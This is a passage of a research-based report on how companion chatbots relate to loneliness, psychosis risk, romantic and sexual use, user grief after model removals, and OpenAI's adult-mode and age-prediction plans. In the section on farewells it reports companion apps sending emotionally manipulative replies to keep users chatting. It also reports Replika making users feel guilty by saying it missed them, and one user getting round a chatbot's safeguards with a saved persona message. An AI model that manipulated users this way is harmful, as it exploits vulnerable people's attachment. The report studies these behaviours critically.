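Suppose two men felt equally isolated in January, but one used a chatbot for company every week and the other never did. If the chatbot user feels more isolated than the other man in May, and the same is true of most such pairs, *b*₁ is positive. The second equation compares people who used chatbots equally in January but differed in how isolated they felt. If those who felt more isolated use chatbots more in May, *b*₂ is positive, and both coefficients can be positive at once.

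Lasting traits make these surveys harder to interpret. A very shy person may be isolated and fond of chatbots for years, and adjusting for one earlier answer about isolation doesn't fully remove the effect of shyness. A stricter model compares people with their own average to see whether they feel more isolated than usual after chatting more than usual, but it needs a lot of data. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a study with three surveys, the stricter model failed to produce a stable solution. In the simpler model, students who felt supported by chatbots were later less lonely, but they also became more anxious about social contact, and that anxiety predicted loneliness.

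Neither model can rule out a cause that changes during the study. Folk and Dunn asked about major life events, such as breakups and moves, but this would miss a slowly developing depression. Each survey also looked back over four months, which can obscure the order of events. If a woman's best friend leaves in the last of those months, she may report much more chatbot use but only slightly more isolation, since she had company for most of the period. The next survey reflects the full increase in her isolation, and the model attributes it to the chatbot.

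A rough measure can produce a similar error. Two people may give the same answer about isolation even though one is lonelier and therefore chats more. The lonelier person will tend to report more isolation later, and chatbot use will appear to be the cause. This could explain why use predicted isolation on a single question but did not predict a loss of connection on the broader measure. Dunn attributes the difference to social connection being a more stable trait, which a few months of chatting would hardly change.

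Some experimental evidence suggests that chatbots affect loneliness. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely. The reduction was larger among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but it did not depend on their usual daily time with AI. Because participants gave up every use of these assistants, the result provides little evidence about companionship in particular.

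### Character.AI users a year later

Most of the people Folk and Dunn surveyed did not use chatbots socially. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 people who already used Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots intensively at the first survey tended to do so at the second. Heavier use at the second survey was associated with lower wellbeing, even after the researchers adjusted for wellbeing at the first. Heavier users also spent less time with other people in person.

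The link between heavy use and wellbeing was small. Based on a calculation from the published coefficients, someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would be at about the 47th percentile of wellbeing instead of the 50th. The abstract states that lower in-person interaction "mainly explained" the links, but the coefficients don't support this, because time with other people accounts for a little under a third of the link. The rest, though larger, was not statistically significant on its own.

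Although the study spanned a year, it also provides limited evidence about which changes came first. Chatbot use at the start had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later. The links between use, time with other people and wellbeing all come from the second survey. Someone who had lost touch with friends around that time might chat more, see fewer people and feel worse, even if the chatbot had no effect.

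Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Intensive users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but adjustment cannot fully make up for the missing intensive users. Of those who returned, 108, or about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots. People who had used them mainly for companionship were no more likely to continue than the others, which is some evidence against the idea that companionship alone makes an app hard to leave.

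In another survey from the same Stanford laboratory, users with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower wellbeing, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). The headline goes further than the evidence, because people who are already unhappy and have few friends may be the ones who turn to a chatbot for support. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) adds that fewer than 12 percent of the roughly 1,000 users gave companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI, yet about half described a chatbot as a friend, companion or partner, so a survey of motives alone would miss most of these relationships.

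### Young adults who screen at elevated risk of psychosis

Hospital records cover people who are already ill. To study people who might become ill, Buck and Maheux surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25, when psychotic disorders often begin, and analysed 952 of the responses (*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, 2026). Participants filled in a 21-item screening questionnaire about experiences such as brief hallucinations and odd beliefs, and rated how much each one distressed them. Buck and Maheux counted a total distress score of 20 or more as elevated risk.

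Twenty-eight percent reached that score, far more than will ever develop a psychotic disorder. A person can reach it by reporting five unusual experiences, each fairly distressing. A high score means that a clinician who examined the person would be more likely to find a real risk, but it is not a diagnosis.

People with high scores were no more likely than others to have tried generative AI, but those who used it did so more often.

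| Among those who had used generative AI | Low score | High score | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it several times a day | 9.9% | 22.0% | 2.56 |
| Used it on the day of the survey | 30.5% | 42.7% | 1.70 |
| Start six or more conversations on a day of use | 9.5% | 18.0% | 2.10 |
| Spend more than 30 minutes per session | 10.4% | 13.3% | 1.32 |

The last difference is small enough to be due to chance, although the abstract lists long use among the findings. High scorers seem to open the chatbot more often but not to stay longer each time. Their odds of seeing it as a therapist were about three times as high as other users', and they were also more likely to see it as a companion, friend or romantic partner. Between 13 and 31 percent of high scorers agreed with individual statements about delusion-like experiences with AI, such as paranoid thoughts about it. Agreeing with a questionnaire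 statement is much weaker evidence of a delusion than a clinician's finding.

Buck and Maheux surveyed people only once, so their results can't establish what causes the link. Frightening experiences may lead someone to a chatbot for an explanation or comfort. Chatting may also make the experiences worse, or loneliness and poor sleep may contribute to both. Part of the link could come from answering style, since people who tend to choose high ratings will score higher on every measure. Consistent with this, psychosis scores correlated weakly even with using AI for routine tasks (0.15). But the correlation with using it for emotional support was stronger (0.33), so answering style is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

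If people chat more because their symptoms have begun, that could also help explain why so many of the Vanderbilt patients were in a first episode. But 78 percent of the high scorers who used AI used it less than several times a day.

### Similar habits, different users

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots, mostly Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. People with longer sessions were slightly lonelier (a correlation of 0.10), but session length accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in loneliness. The link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for personality, social networks and other factors. A small social network and a tendency to worry were much better predictors of loneliness.

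Liu and colleagues then sorted the users into seven types. The table shows how many standard deviations each type was from the average user.

| Type | Share of users | Loneliness | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate users | 23% | −0.63 | −0.28 |
| Fulfilled dependent users | 18% | −0.24 | +0.75 |
| Lonely light users | 15% | +0.60 | 0.00 |
| Lonely moderate users | 14% | +0.68 | +0.59 |
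| AI-wary light users | 12% | −0.54 | −1.00 |
| Socially challenged frequent users | 11% | +0.70 | +0.14 |
| Disengaged light users | 8% | −0.01 | −0.56 |

The fulfilled dependent users had the longest sessions and the highest scores for problematic use. Yet they were less lonely than average, had adequate social lives and reported that chatbots had improved their interactions with people. The lonely moderate users scored nearly as high on problematic use, but they had few social contacts and preferred chatbots to people.

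These types are less distinct than their names suggest. The standard measure of how well people fit their own group runs from −1 to 1, and here it averaged −0.04, meaning the typical user was about as close to another group as to their own. Liu and colleagues acknowledge "some overlap", which understates it. The types usefully describe common combinations, but a clinician could not reliably assign a patient to one.

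A newer analysis also found that users who feel close to their AI need not be lonely. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) divided 467 British and American users into five groups, mainly by how close they felt to their AI and how useful they found it. The closest group averaged 2.6 on a seven-point loneliness scale, compared with 4.1 for the most detached. But the closest group had only about 30 people, and group membership explained just 4 percent of the variation in loneliness.

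Group membership explained 34 percent of the variation in how far the AI met people's need for closeness, partly because the researchers had used feelings of closeness to form the groups. People did not seem to need to believe a chatbot was sentient to bond strongly with it. Even the users who felt closest to their AI averaged just below the midpoint of the scale when asked whether it could feel.

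### Do dependence scales count affection as a symptom?

Liu and colleagues measured problematic use with a questionnaire adapted from one about internet use. The original covers compulsive use, preoccupation and harm to daily life, but also a preference for socialising online and going online to feel better. A housebound man who cheers himself up with a chat every evening would score higher on the last two even if the habit did him no harm. This may be one reason a group of users can appear both dependent and fulfilled.

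A newer questionnaire, the LLM-D12, separates dependence on a chatbot for tasks from emotional dependence, much as Sarma's planned screening tool would. This avoids mixing use for work with use for comfort, but it doesn't establish when seeking comfort from a chatbot becomes dependence.

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how emotional reliance differs from overreliance in people's actual conversations with chatbots. They define emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support, and overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that weakens a person's autonomy. They drew up a list of 14 behaviours relevant to overreliance and searched for them in 114 chat logs from 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, after removing logs that contained only fictional role-play. Three to five people read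 each log. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2 percent of the logs, and harm linked to the AI appeared in 10.5 percent (12 logs).

The first figure mostly reflects ordinary closeness. Two behaviours, sharing one's private life and treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, make up 62 percent of the 1,711 instances. One user met the definition of treating the chatbot as a companion by asking it for a story about its life as a spy. Three other behaviours come much closer to emotional dependence: claiming that the chatbot was uniquely important, saying there was no need to talk to anyone else, and compulsively returning to the chat. Together these three account for 22 instances, in at most 11 of the 114 logs.

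That narrower count is probably too low. Among the users whose logs had usable dates, the typical history covered only a few hours, too short to show that someone kept coming back against their own wishes. A person who has stopped seeing friends may also never tell the chatbot.

The count of harms, by contrast, is too broad. Its distress category included a man's reaction when he told Replika that his wife was cheating and it asked for his name, which was a bad reply but hardly evidence of dependence. "Dependency" was also a category of harm, so overreliance and harm overlap partly by definition. The researchers' examples of dependency and attachment include a woman thanking her chatbot for making her feel better. Nguyen and colleagues stress that no single behaviour establishes dependence, and they warn against treating close relationships with AI as an illness.

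The same person can therefore look well on one scale and unwell on another. For example, a woman might tell her AI companion about her day, regard it as a friend and feel better afterwards. Sahandi and Banks would count her closeness as a benefit, while the Nguyen team would find two behaviours relevant to overreliance. Neither result would show whether she can stop using the companion when she wants to, or whether she still spends time with her family.

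### What users say they gain

Many users value being able to talk without fear of judgement. Participants in the Liu survey said they discussed their problems in private and had casual conversations without the pressure they feel with people. Curiosity and entertainment were more common reasons for starting to use a chatbot than companionship (about 12 percent) or improving themselves or their social skills (about 7 percent).

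The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Dunn and colleagues in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who rehearsed it with AI were more likely to have the conversation than those who used AI for something unrelated. This use differs from keeping a companion because the chatbot helped people approach someone else.

The most serious benefit users report is relief from suicidal thoughts. One woman in the Nguyen study, who treated a chatbot named Alaric as her romantic partner, told it that it had saved her and helped keep her alive. Her account should be taken seriously, but it can't show what would have happened without Alaric, and people who died can't report that a chatbot didn't help them. The relationship also hurt her. She felt guilty for not spending more time with Alaric and feared that it had lost interest, because it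 no longer sent her poems and gifts.

Surveys of current users probably overstate such benefits. The Liu survey, for instance, included only people who had used a chatbot weekly for at least a month. Someone who tried a companion app, felt worse and deleted it after a week would have been excluded.

### Who appears most at risk, and who appears to benefit

People who have few human contacts and turn to a chatbot for emotional support seem to have the lowest wellbeing. Their risk is probably greater if they also find the chatbot hard to stop using or see other people less because of it. Young adults with distressing unusual experiences also deserve attention, because they use chatbots more often and are more likely to treat them as therapists. But both groups would probably report lower wellbeing than average even without chatbots. The surveys can help a doctor or a company decide whom to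 ask about chatbot use, but they can't show how much of the distress it causes.

The people who do well mostly have friends, use chatbots moderately and don't rely on them for all their support. They might do just as well without a chatbot. The fulfilled dependent users are more informative, because they have long sessions and high scores for problematic use but also active social lives. A rule based only on hours of use would treat them the same as people who are withdrawing from everyone they know.

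It is least clear what to advise severely lonely people. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving but should not replace proper meals. Severely lonely people have the most to gain from any company, but they may also be the most likely to withdraw further. Dunn says whether chatbots help them is "really an urgent question".

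## What is known about romantic and sexual features in particular

People who treat a chatbot as a romantic partner feel closer to it than people who treat one as a friend, and many grieve when a company changes or withdraws it. Researchers do not know whether romance or sex with a chatbot causes illness in people who would have stayed well with a friendly one. The trials described earlier compared warm chatbots with cold ones but did not test romance. The review *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* describes research on romantic use as observational and still at an early stage.

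The ideal study would compare romantic users with otherwise similar people who have a chatbot friend. This is difficult because romance and companionship so often occur together. On Character.AI, for example, *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) found that only 5 percent of popular characters had descriptions of a non-intimate relationship. Most of the other descriptions were explicitly intimate or hinted that the relationship could be. Users can still talk to these characters about other things, such as homework.

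### Who has a chatbot partner

*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports that in a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, 15 percent of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. In the Elon survey, the rate was about 4 percent among online adults under 45. The two surveys covered different age groups and asked different questions, so the true rate among young couples remains uncertain.

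*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that roughly half of Replika's users are in a romantic relationship with it. The researchers asked 101 users from Reddit forums to rate their relationships with various people, products and brands. On average, these users felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, and only a close family member scored higher. Users in a romantic relationship with Replika felt closer to it than those who saw it as a friend did.

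This is fairly direct evidence that romance and stronger attachment go together, but not that romance causes the attachment. Replika charged users to make the chatbot a partner or spouse, so those who paid may already have been attached. The sample was also unusual, since its members felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands.

Studies of online posts give conflicting impressions of how these relationships go. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. Seventy-one percent mentioned no harm, 9.5 percent described emotional dependence or addiction, and 4.6 percent described confusion about what was real. Only 1.1 percent described the chatbot replacing human relationships, and 0.7 percent described the poster hiding the AI relationship from a human partner. These figures may understate harm, because people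 rarely list every problem in a post and those who join a community for AI partners probably like having one.

*Technically Love* (2026), which also studied Reddit, found clearly positive and affectionate accounts of AI partners in only about 6 percent of posts. In other posts, users blamed the chatbots for emotional instability or trouble with human partners, but were reluctant to delete them even when they thought it might be necessary for their health. The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because a post about a technical fault, for example, may describe neither harm nor affection. Neither study can show what share of romantic users are doing well.

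### What young adults say about their AI partners

Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had begun a romance with a chatbot when they were between 18 and 25. Most shared screenshots of key moments from their chats. Six had used general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek instead of companion apps.

Most users thought their chatbot relationship had been good for them overall. Many had started one because they were lonely, had unsupportive families or were unhappy in love. One man with autism saw his therapist twice a week and used his chatbot "boyfriends" to calm down between sessions, often at his family's suggestion. A woman with depression and anxiety took her medication more regularly because her companion reminded her. Another man stopped both his medication and his therapy after his companion helped him manage stress. He considered this a success, but Chen and Hiniker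 point out that patients should usually decide with their therapist when to end treatment.

Several participants also described something close to emotional dependence. One woman's chats grew from two hours to the whole day, and she skipped classes and stopped studying for exams. Another compared being without her companion to drug withdrawal. Seven of the 16 had broken up with their chatbot, and five of those seven went back, some because they were lonely again. Others left without much difficulty once an exam period or the pain of a human breakup had passed.

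Four participants wondered or believed that they might one day share a reality with their companion. One imagined waking in his companion's arms after his death. Another heard a noise while cycling home in tears and stopped to look for his companion, thinking she might have entered the real world. He later described this as a fixation. No clinician assessed these participants, and hoping for a reunion after death is not in itself a delusion. But four cases in such a small group are enough to justify asking romantic users about these beliefs in a larger study.

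The effects on human relationships varied just as much. One woman practised conversation with her companion and then made friends at college more easily. A man whose former girlfriend had been controlling said his companion had shown him a healthier relationship. But one participant had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend, and a man said he now wanted a partner who was "a little more obedient". Another woman felt she had already experienced an ideal relationship and could accept an arranged marriage without love.

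Chen and Hiniker recruited partly through online communities for AI companions, so their interviews can't show how common these effects are. They also didn't interview similar people with chatbot friends, and they relied on participants' own explanations. For example, a woman who feels more confident after a summer with a chatbot might have gained that confidence by starting college.

### Sexual use need not involve attachment

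Some people use a chatbot for sex much as others use pornography. An 18-year-old in the Chen and Hiniker study would tell his chatbot companion briefly about his day and then ask to talk about sex. He did most of the talking, rarely asked how she felt, and lost interest when his exams ended. He later regretted the relationship but did not struggle to leave it. The man with autism also valued talking openly about sex and having it with his chatbot, but he called the chatbot his boyfriend, felt lonely without it and said he could not stop.

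A survey question about "sexual chat" would put both men in the same category. Their experiences suggest that the risk may depend more on attachment than on explicit content, although two cases can't establish that.

Erotic role-play can also become entangled with a delusion. One of the 19 harmed users whose logs Moore and colleagues collected repeatedly role-played sex with a chatbot. Despite safeguards, the user restored the chatbot's personality with a saved message, which the chatbot described as a kind of scaffolding for consciousness. Among the 19 users, romantic messages also tended to occur in longer conversations. Neither finding shows that sex or romance started the users' problems.

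### The loss of erotic role-play on Replika

When a company removes a feature for everyone at once, researchers can compare users before and after a change the users did not choose. This avoids the problem that people who give up a chatbot on their own may differ from those who keep it.

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play worldwide. Companions that had joined in before now changed the subject. One user told Reuters that the change was "like losing a relationship" (*Limits on erotic roleplay sparks backlash among AI chat app users*).

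De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 per day before the change to 141 per day after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. The share of posts that were negative rose by 11 percentage points, but it had fallen by 1 point over the same dates in 2022, so the season is unlikely to explain the increase.

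The researchers also searched for phrases that suggest mental health problems, such as "I want to die" and "I feel alone". These appeared in 4 of 3,072 posts before the change (0.13 percent) and 63 of 9,721 posts after it (0.65 percent). Their share rose fivefold, but only to about one post in 150. By comparison, 321 posts mentioned refunds. When the researchers read 100 posts related to serious mental health problems, 34 explicitly described such problems, and 32 blamed changes to Replika.

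These numbers probably understate some people's distress, because a person in crisis may not post at all, and overstate how common distress was, because an angry user may post many times. The change also drew far more people into the discussion, so the posts before and after it may come from different users. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their study cannot establish causation.

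It also can't separate the loss of sex from the loss of affection. Even free users, who had never had access to erotic role-play, complained that their Replika's personality had changed. To test the effect of such a change, the researchers asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Users rated how much they would mourn at 51 out of 100 when the update made their companion cold and uninterested in them, and at 8 when nothing changed. The option of restoring the old companion lowered the higher rating to 39. The scenario described rejection without mentioning the loss of sex, so much of the grief over Replika may have come from feeling that a familiar partner had gone.

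On 24 March, Replika gave users who had joined before February the option of restoring their old companion, including erotic role-play. The researchers' Reddit data end in February, so they cannot show whether those users recovered.

### An earlier change at Replika

Something similar had happened to Replika users in late 2020, when the company moved many free features into a paid subscription. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2022) studied 582 Reddit posts about Replika and mental health from 2017 to 2021. After the change, some users wrote that they had lost a friend or romantic partner because they could not afford the subscription. Several mentioned self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

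Laestadius and colleagues also found harm that did not depend on losing access. Replika told users that it was lonely and missed them, and some felt guilty about leaving it alone. One user imagined his Replika sitting by the phone, waiting for him. The researchers call this "role-taking": users put themselves in the chatbot's position and try to meet its supposed needs. Role-taking distinguishes emotional dependence on a companion from dependence on something like a game, which is not presented as suffering when the player stops.

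In total, 218 posts described negative experiences and 144 described positive ones. But the researchers had searched for terms such as "depression" and "suicide", so these figures do not describe Replika users in general. Most lonely users said they had been lonely before they started using Replika. Some suicidal users said Replika had helped them, and one called it a "lifeline".

### The retirement of GPT-4o

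OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it within days after protests. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Nolan (2025) reports in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* that users mourned both friendships and romances after the first removal. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had cried all morning.

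Grief was a large part of the protest, but users had other reasons too. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the first removal. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13 percent described depending on it for work or other tasks, and some did both. Many users also objected to losing the choice of which model to use, especially if they were paying.

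Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts that used the hashtag up to the end of March 2026. Posting peaked around the final retirement. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, 29 percent cited users' rights, and 28 percent cited the lack of an equivalent. A post could give two reasons. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief rather than a rational assessment of lost capability, but Wu's results suggest it was a mix of the two.

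The protest in February was larger than the one in August, despite two weeks' notice of the removal. This is weak evidence that notice does not help, because the second removal was permanent and the movement had had six months to organise. The posts Wu studied also came from only 6,270 accounts, and those Lai studied came from 381.

The GPT-4o studies provide less evidence about mental health than the Replika study does. People used the hashtag to protest, so there are no posts from an ordinary month to compare with those from the weeks after each removal. Neither Lai nor Wu separated users who had a romantic relationship with the chatbot from those who considered it a friend, and neither measured whether anyone became depressed or suicidal.

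### Why grief does not show that the chatbot was harmful

Distress after losing a chatbot shows that a person was attached to it, but not whether they would have been better off without it, just as a widower's grief does not show that his marriage was bad for him. The invented loneliness scores below, out of 100, illustrate how two women could react to losing the same chatbot.

| | Before the chatbot | While using it | A week after losing it | Six months later |
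|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60 | 45 | 75 | 60 |
| Beth | 60 | 70 | 80 | 55 |

The chatbot has helped Anna but made Beth lonelier. When the company withdraws it, Anna's loneliness score rises by 30 points and Beth's by only 10. Someone who read their posts that week would probably conclude that the chatbot had harmed Anna more.

If users who lost a companion were generally doing better six months later than they had been while using it, and similar people who kept their companions had not also improved, that would suggest the use had been harming them. None of the studies of Replika or GPT-4o followed people this way. In the experiment described earlier, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely, but they were not mourning a partner.

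The grief still counts as a harm. A company or regulator can end a person's relationship with a chatbot, and the person may not know this when the relationship starts. Distress during separation can also be a sign of dependence, but Anna's loneliness scores alone can't show whether she was dependent.

Partial restrictions can also cause distress. One woman in the Chen and Hiniker study declared her love to a chatbot that kept telling her to love someone in the real world. She found this painful but persisted for three or four days until it agreed to be her partner. A man said he felt bad when his companion reminded him that it was an AI.

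### Chatbots that don't want the user to leave

Some companion apps try to keep users talking when they say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The researchers judged whether the companion's last reply was emotionally manipulative.

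The rate of manipulative replies to farewells was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.AI and 13.5 percent for Chai. The average for these five apps was 37.4 percent. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion can function without them. Including Flourish, 31 percent of the 1,200 replies were manipulative. The study's abstract describes "1,200 real farewells", but the farewells did not come from real users.

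The researchers defined manipulation broadly. The most common type suggested the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which some people would find merely friendly. Replies implying that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot made up 21 percent of the manipulative ones, or about 8 percent of all replies from the five apps. Many users would never see these replies because they leave without saying goodbye. In three sets of real conversations with other chatbots, 12 to 23 percent included a farewell, though the share was above half in some of the longest conversations.

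To test whether the replies keep people chatting, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with one of six replies, assigned at random. People could then leave immediately or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Type of reply | Example | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care." | 0.23 | 16 |
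| Needy | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 1.59 | 63 |
| Curiosity | "I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 |

All five manipulative replies made people stay longer, but the effect was smaller than the abstract's "up to 14×" suggests, because people who got a neutral reply sent almost no further messages. Even the curiosity reply kept people only about 80 seconds longer, and the neediness reply added less than one message on average.

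Curiosity explained much of the effect of the most successful reply, while anger helped to explain why people answered the others. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of those who kept writing, three-quarters said again that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely. In a later experiment, such replies also made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that uses them may prolong a conversation briefly but lose the customer.

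Guilt had no measurable effect, but the participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to matter less in such a short relationship. The Replika users in the Laestadius study, who felt guilty about leaving their companions alone, might respond much more strongly to a needy reply. The experiment shows that these tactics can work on people who have just met a chatbot, but it did not measure how much time they add for someone in a long romantic relationship with one.

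### How far the comparison with pornography goes

Frequent use of pornography or chatbots is not necessarily problematic. The World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, ICD-11, includes compulsive sexual behaviour disorder, but distress that comes entirely from moral disapproval does not count towards a diagnosis. A man may use an erotic chatbot every night without having a disorder, or feel terrible about using one once a month because he thinks it is wrong.

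Shame is common among people with AI partners. Several of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed hid the relationship or felt guilty about it. One woman had begun to question herself after watching videos that mocked people like her. Her shame came at least partly from other people's reactions, so it is not good evidence that the chatbot itself was harmful.

Compulsive sexual use of chatbots seems to occur. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes users who felt hooked because they could get exactly the sexual content they wanted whenever they wanted it. The study treats sex as one use of chatbots rather than as a separate type of addiction. Online pornography is also varied and always available, so findings about compulsive pornography use may apply to sexual chatbot use.

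The comparison with pornography fails when the chatbot acts as a partner. Unlike a video, the chatbot can remember a user's divorce, say it loves him and ask him to stay. *In a lonely world, AI 'companions' come with psychological risks* (You, Boerma and Koo) describes Ani, a flirtatious character in the Grok app that adapts to each user and scores their interactions with an "Affection System" that includes a sexually explicit mode. A user might return for the sex, the affection or a higher score. Research on pornography provides little evidence about grief after an update or the belief that a character is conscious.

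There is very little evidence on erotic chat itself. It comes mainly from about 90 people in the Elon survey who reported sexual chat, a few interviewees, posts by users who feel addicted, and reactions to Replika's withdrawal of erotic features, when users lost sex and affection at the same time. None of these sources compares erotic users with similar people whose chatbot is affectionate but not sexual, or follows both groups over time. Risk estimates therefore have to rely on research on companionship. They may be too high for someone who writes an explicit scene and closes the app, and too low for someone who has sexual chats with the same devoted character every night.

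## What companies and laws allow adults

Neither California nor New York, two of the most active US states in regulating chatbots, bans erotic chat between a chatbot and an adult. Companies therefore mostly decide what to offer adults. OpenAI promised erotica in ChatGPT in October 2025 but put the plan on hold five months later, while xAI gave its chatbot Grok a highly sexualised companion. New laws in both states will still affect adults from 2027, because companies that have to keep companion features away from minors must first determine which users are adults.

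### OpenAI's "adult mode"

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. The company planned to launch the feature that December. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), Altman was confident that the company could keep minors out and wanted to "treat adult users like adults". He also wrote that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world", a claim about adult autonomy that has to be argued separately.

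Hours before the announcement, OpenAI had introduced a council of eight outside experts on wellbeing. Its members, listed in OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, include a former paediatrician and psychologists who work on digital tools for mental health. The council advises OpenAI but does not decide what the company releases.

OpenAI briefed its council of wellbeing advisors on adult mode in January 2026, and the members all objected. They argued that erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to reach it. One member cited users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the council that it meant to go ahead. These details come from a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned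 against erotic mode*.

The warning about dependence was based on expert judgement, since none of the trials described earlier tested erotic chat. The warning about minors was easier to check because OpenAI was already measuring how often its system mistook minors for adults.

According to The Decoder, employees also feared compulsive use, a drift toward more extreme content, and the loss of real relationships. OpenAI struggled to allow erotica while blocking scenes of child sexual abuse or sex without consent. The Next Web reports that when engineers trained models on data with sexual content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes a planned text-only feature, which an OpenAI spokesperson called smut rather than pornography.

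OpenAI moved the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the feature again to work on higher priorities, and on 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved it indefinitely. OpenAI told the newspaper that it wanted to do "long-term research" on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments before making a decision. Android Authority also reported that OpenAI had confirmed the hold.

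Money may have mattered as much as safety in OpenAI's decision. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that some investors saw a "relatively small upside" for the risk to the company's reputation. The decision is weak evidence about how dangerous erotic chat is, because companies also consider profit when deciding whether to offer a product.

OpenAI has not cancelled its plan for an adult mode in ChatGPT. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* reported that the mode still had no launch date. Users could discuss sexual health and relationships with ChatGPT, but it could refuse requests for explicit material.

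### What a 12 percent error would mean

OpenAI's main tool for keeping minors out of adult mode was age prediction, which estimates a user's age from signals such as behaviour instead of checking a document. At one point, the system misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate would have given about 12 million of them access. Engadget reports that OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof.

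The 12 million figure includes all minors who could have opened an erotic chat, whether or not they would have. If one in ten had tried it, that would be 1.2 million. The 12 million also excludes teenagers who use a parent's account. An additional document check would have lowered the number but given adults somewhat less privacy.

A company can usually miss fewer minors by classing more doubtful cases as under 18, but then it turns away more adults. The table assumes 100 million minors and 800 million adults a week. Only the 12 percent figure comes from reports about OpenAI, and the other percentages are invented to show the trade-off.

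| Minors classed as adults | Adults classed as minors | Minors let in | Adults kept out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2% | 12 million | 16 million |
| 5% | 5% | 5 million | 40 million |
| 1% | 15% | 1 million | 120 million |

The Next Web gives a different figure, an error rate of about 10 percent across users. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but if both were right, ChatGPT would misclassify 90 million of 900 million users. It would treat 78 million adults as minors and 12 million minors as adults.

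Age estimation can already mistake adults for teenagers. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 18 August 2026, OpenAI began moving everyone it estimates to be under 18 into a separate version of ChatGPT. In this version, the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence, call itself a friend or imply that it has feelings. A 30-year-old mistaken for a teenager could find that a chatbot she had treated as a partner has become distant overnight. The change would resemble the 2023 Replika update, but would affect one person at a time.

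The restrictions may also fail to protect teenagers even when a company correctly identifies them as minors. In October 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media had tested the teen version and found that promised safeguards did not work as described.

### What other companies offer

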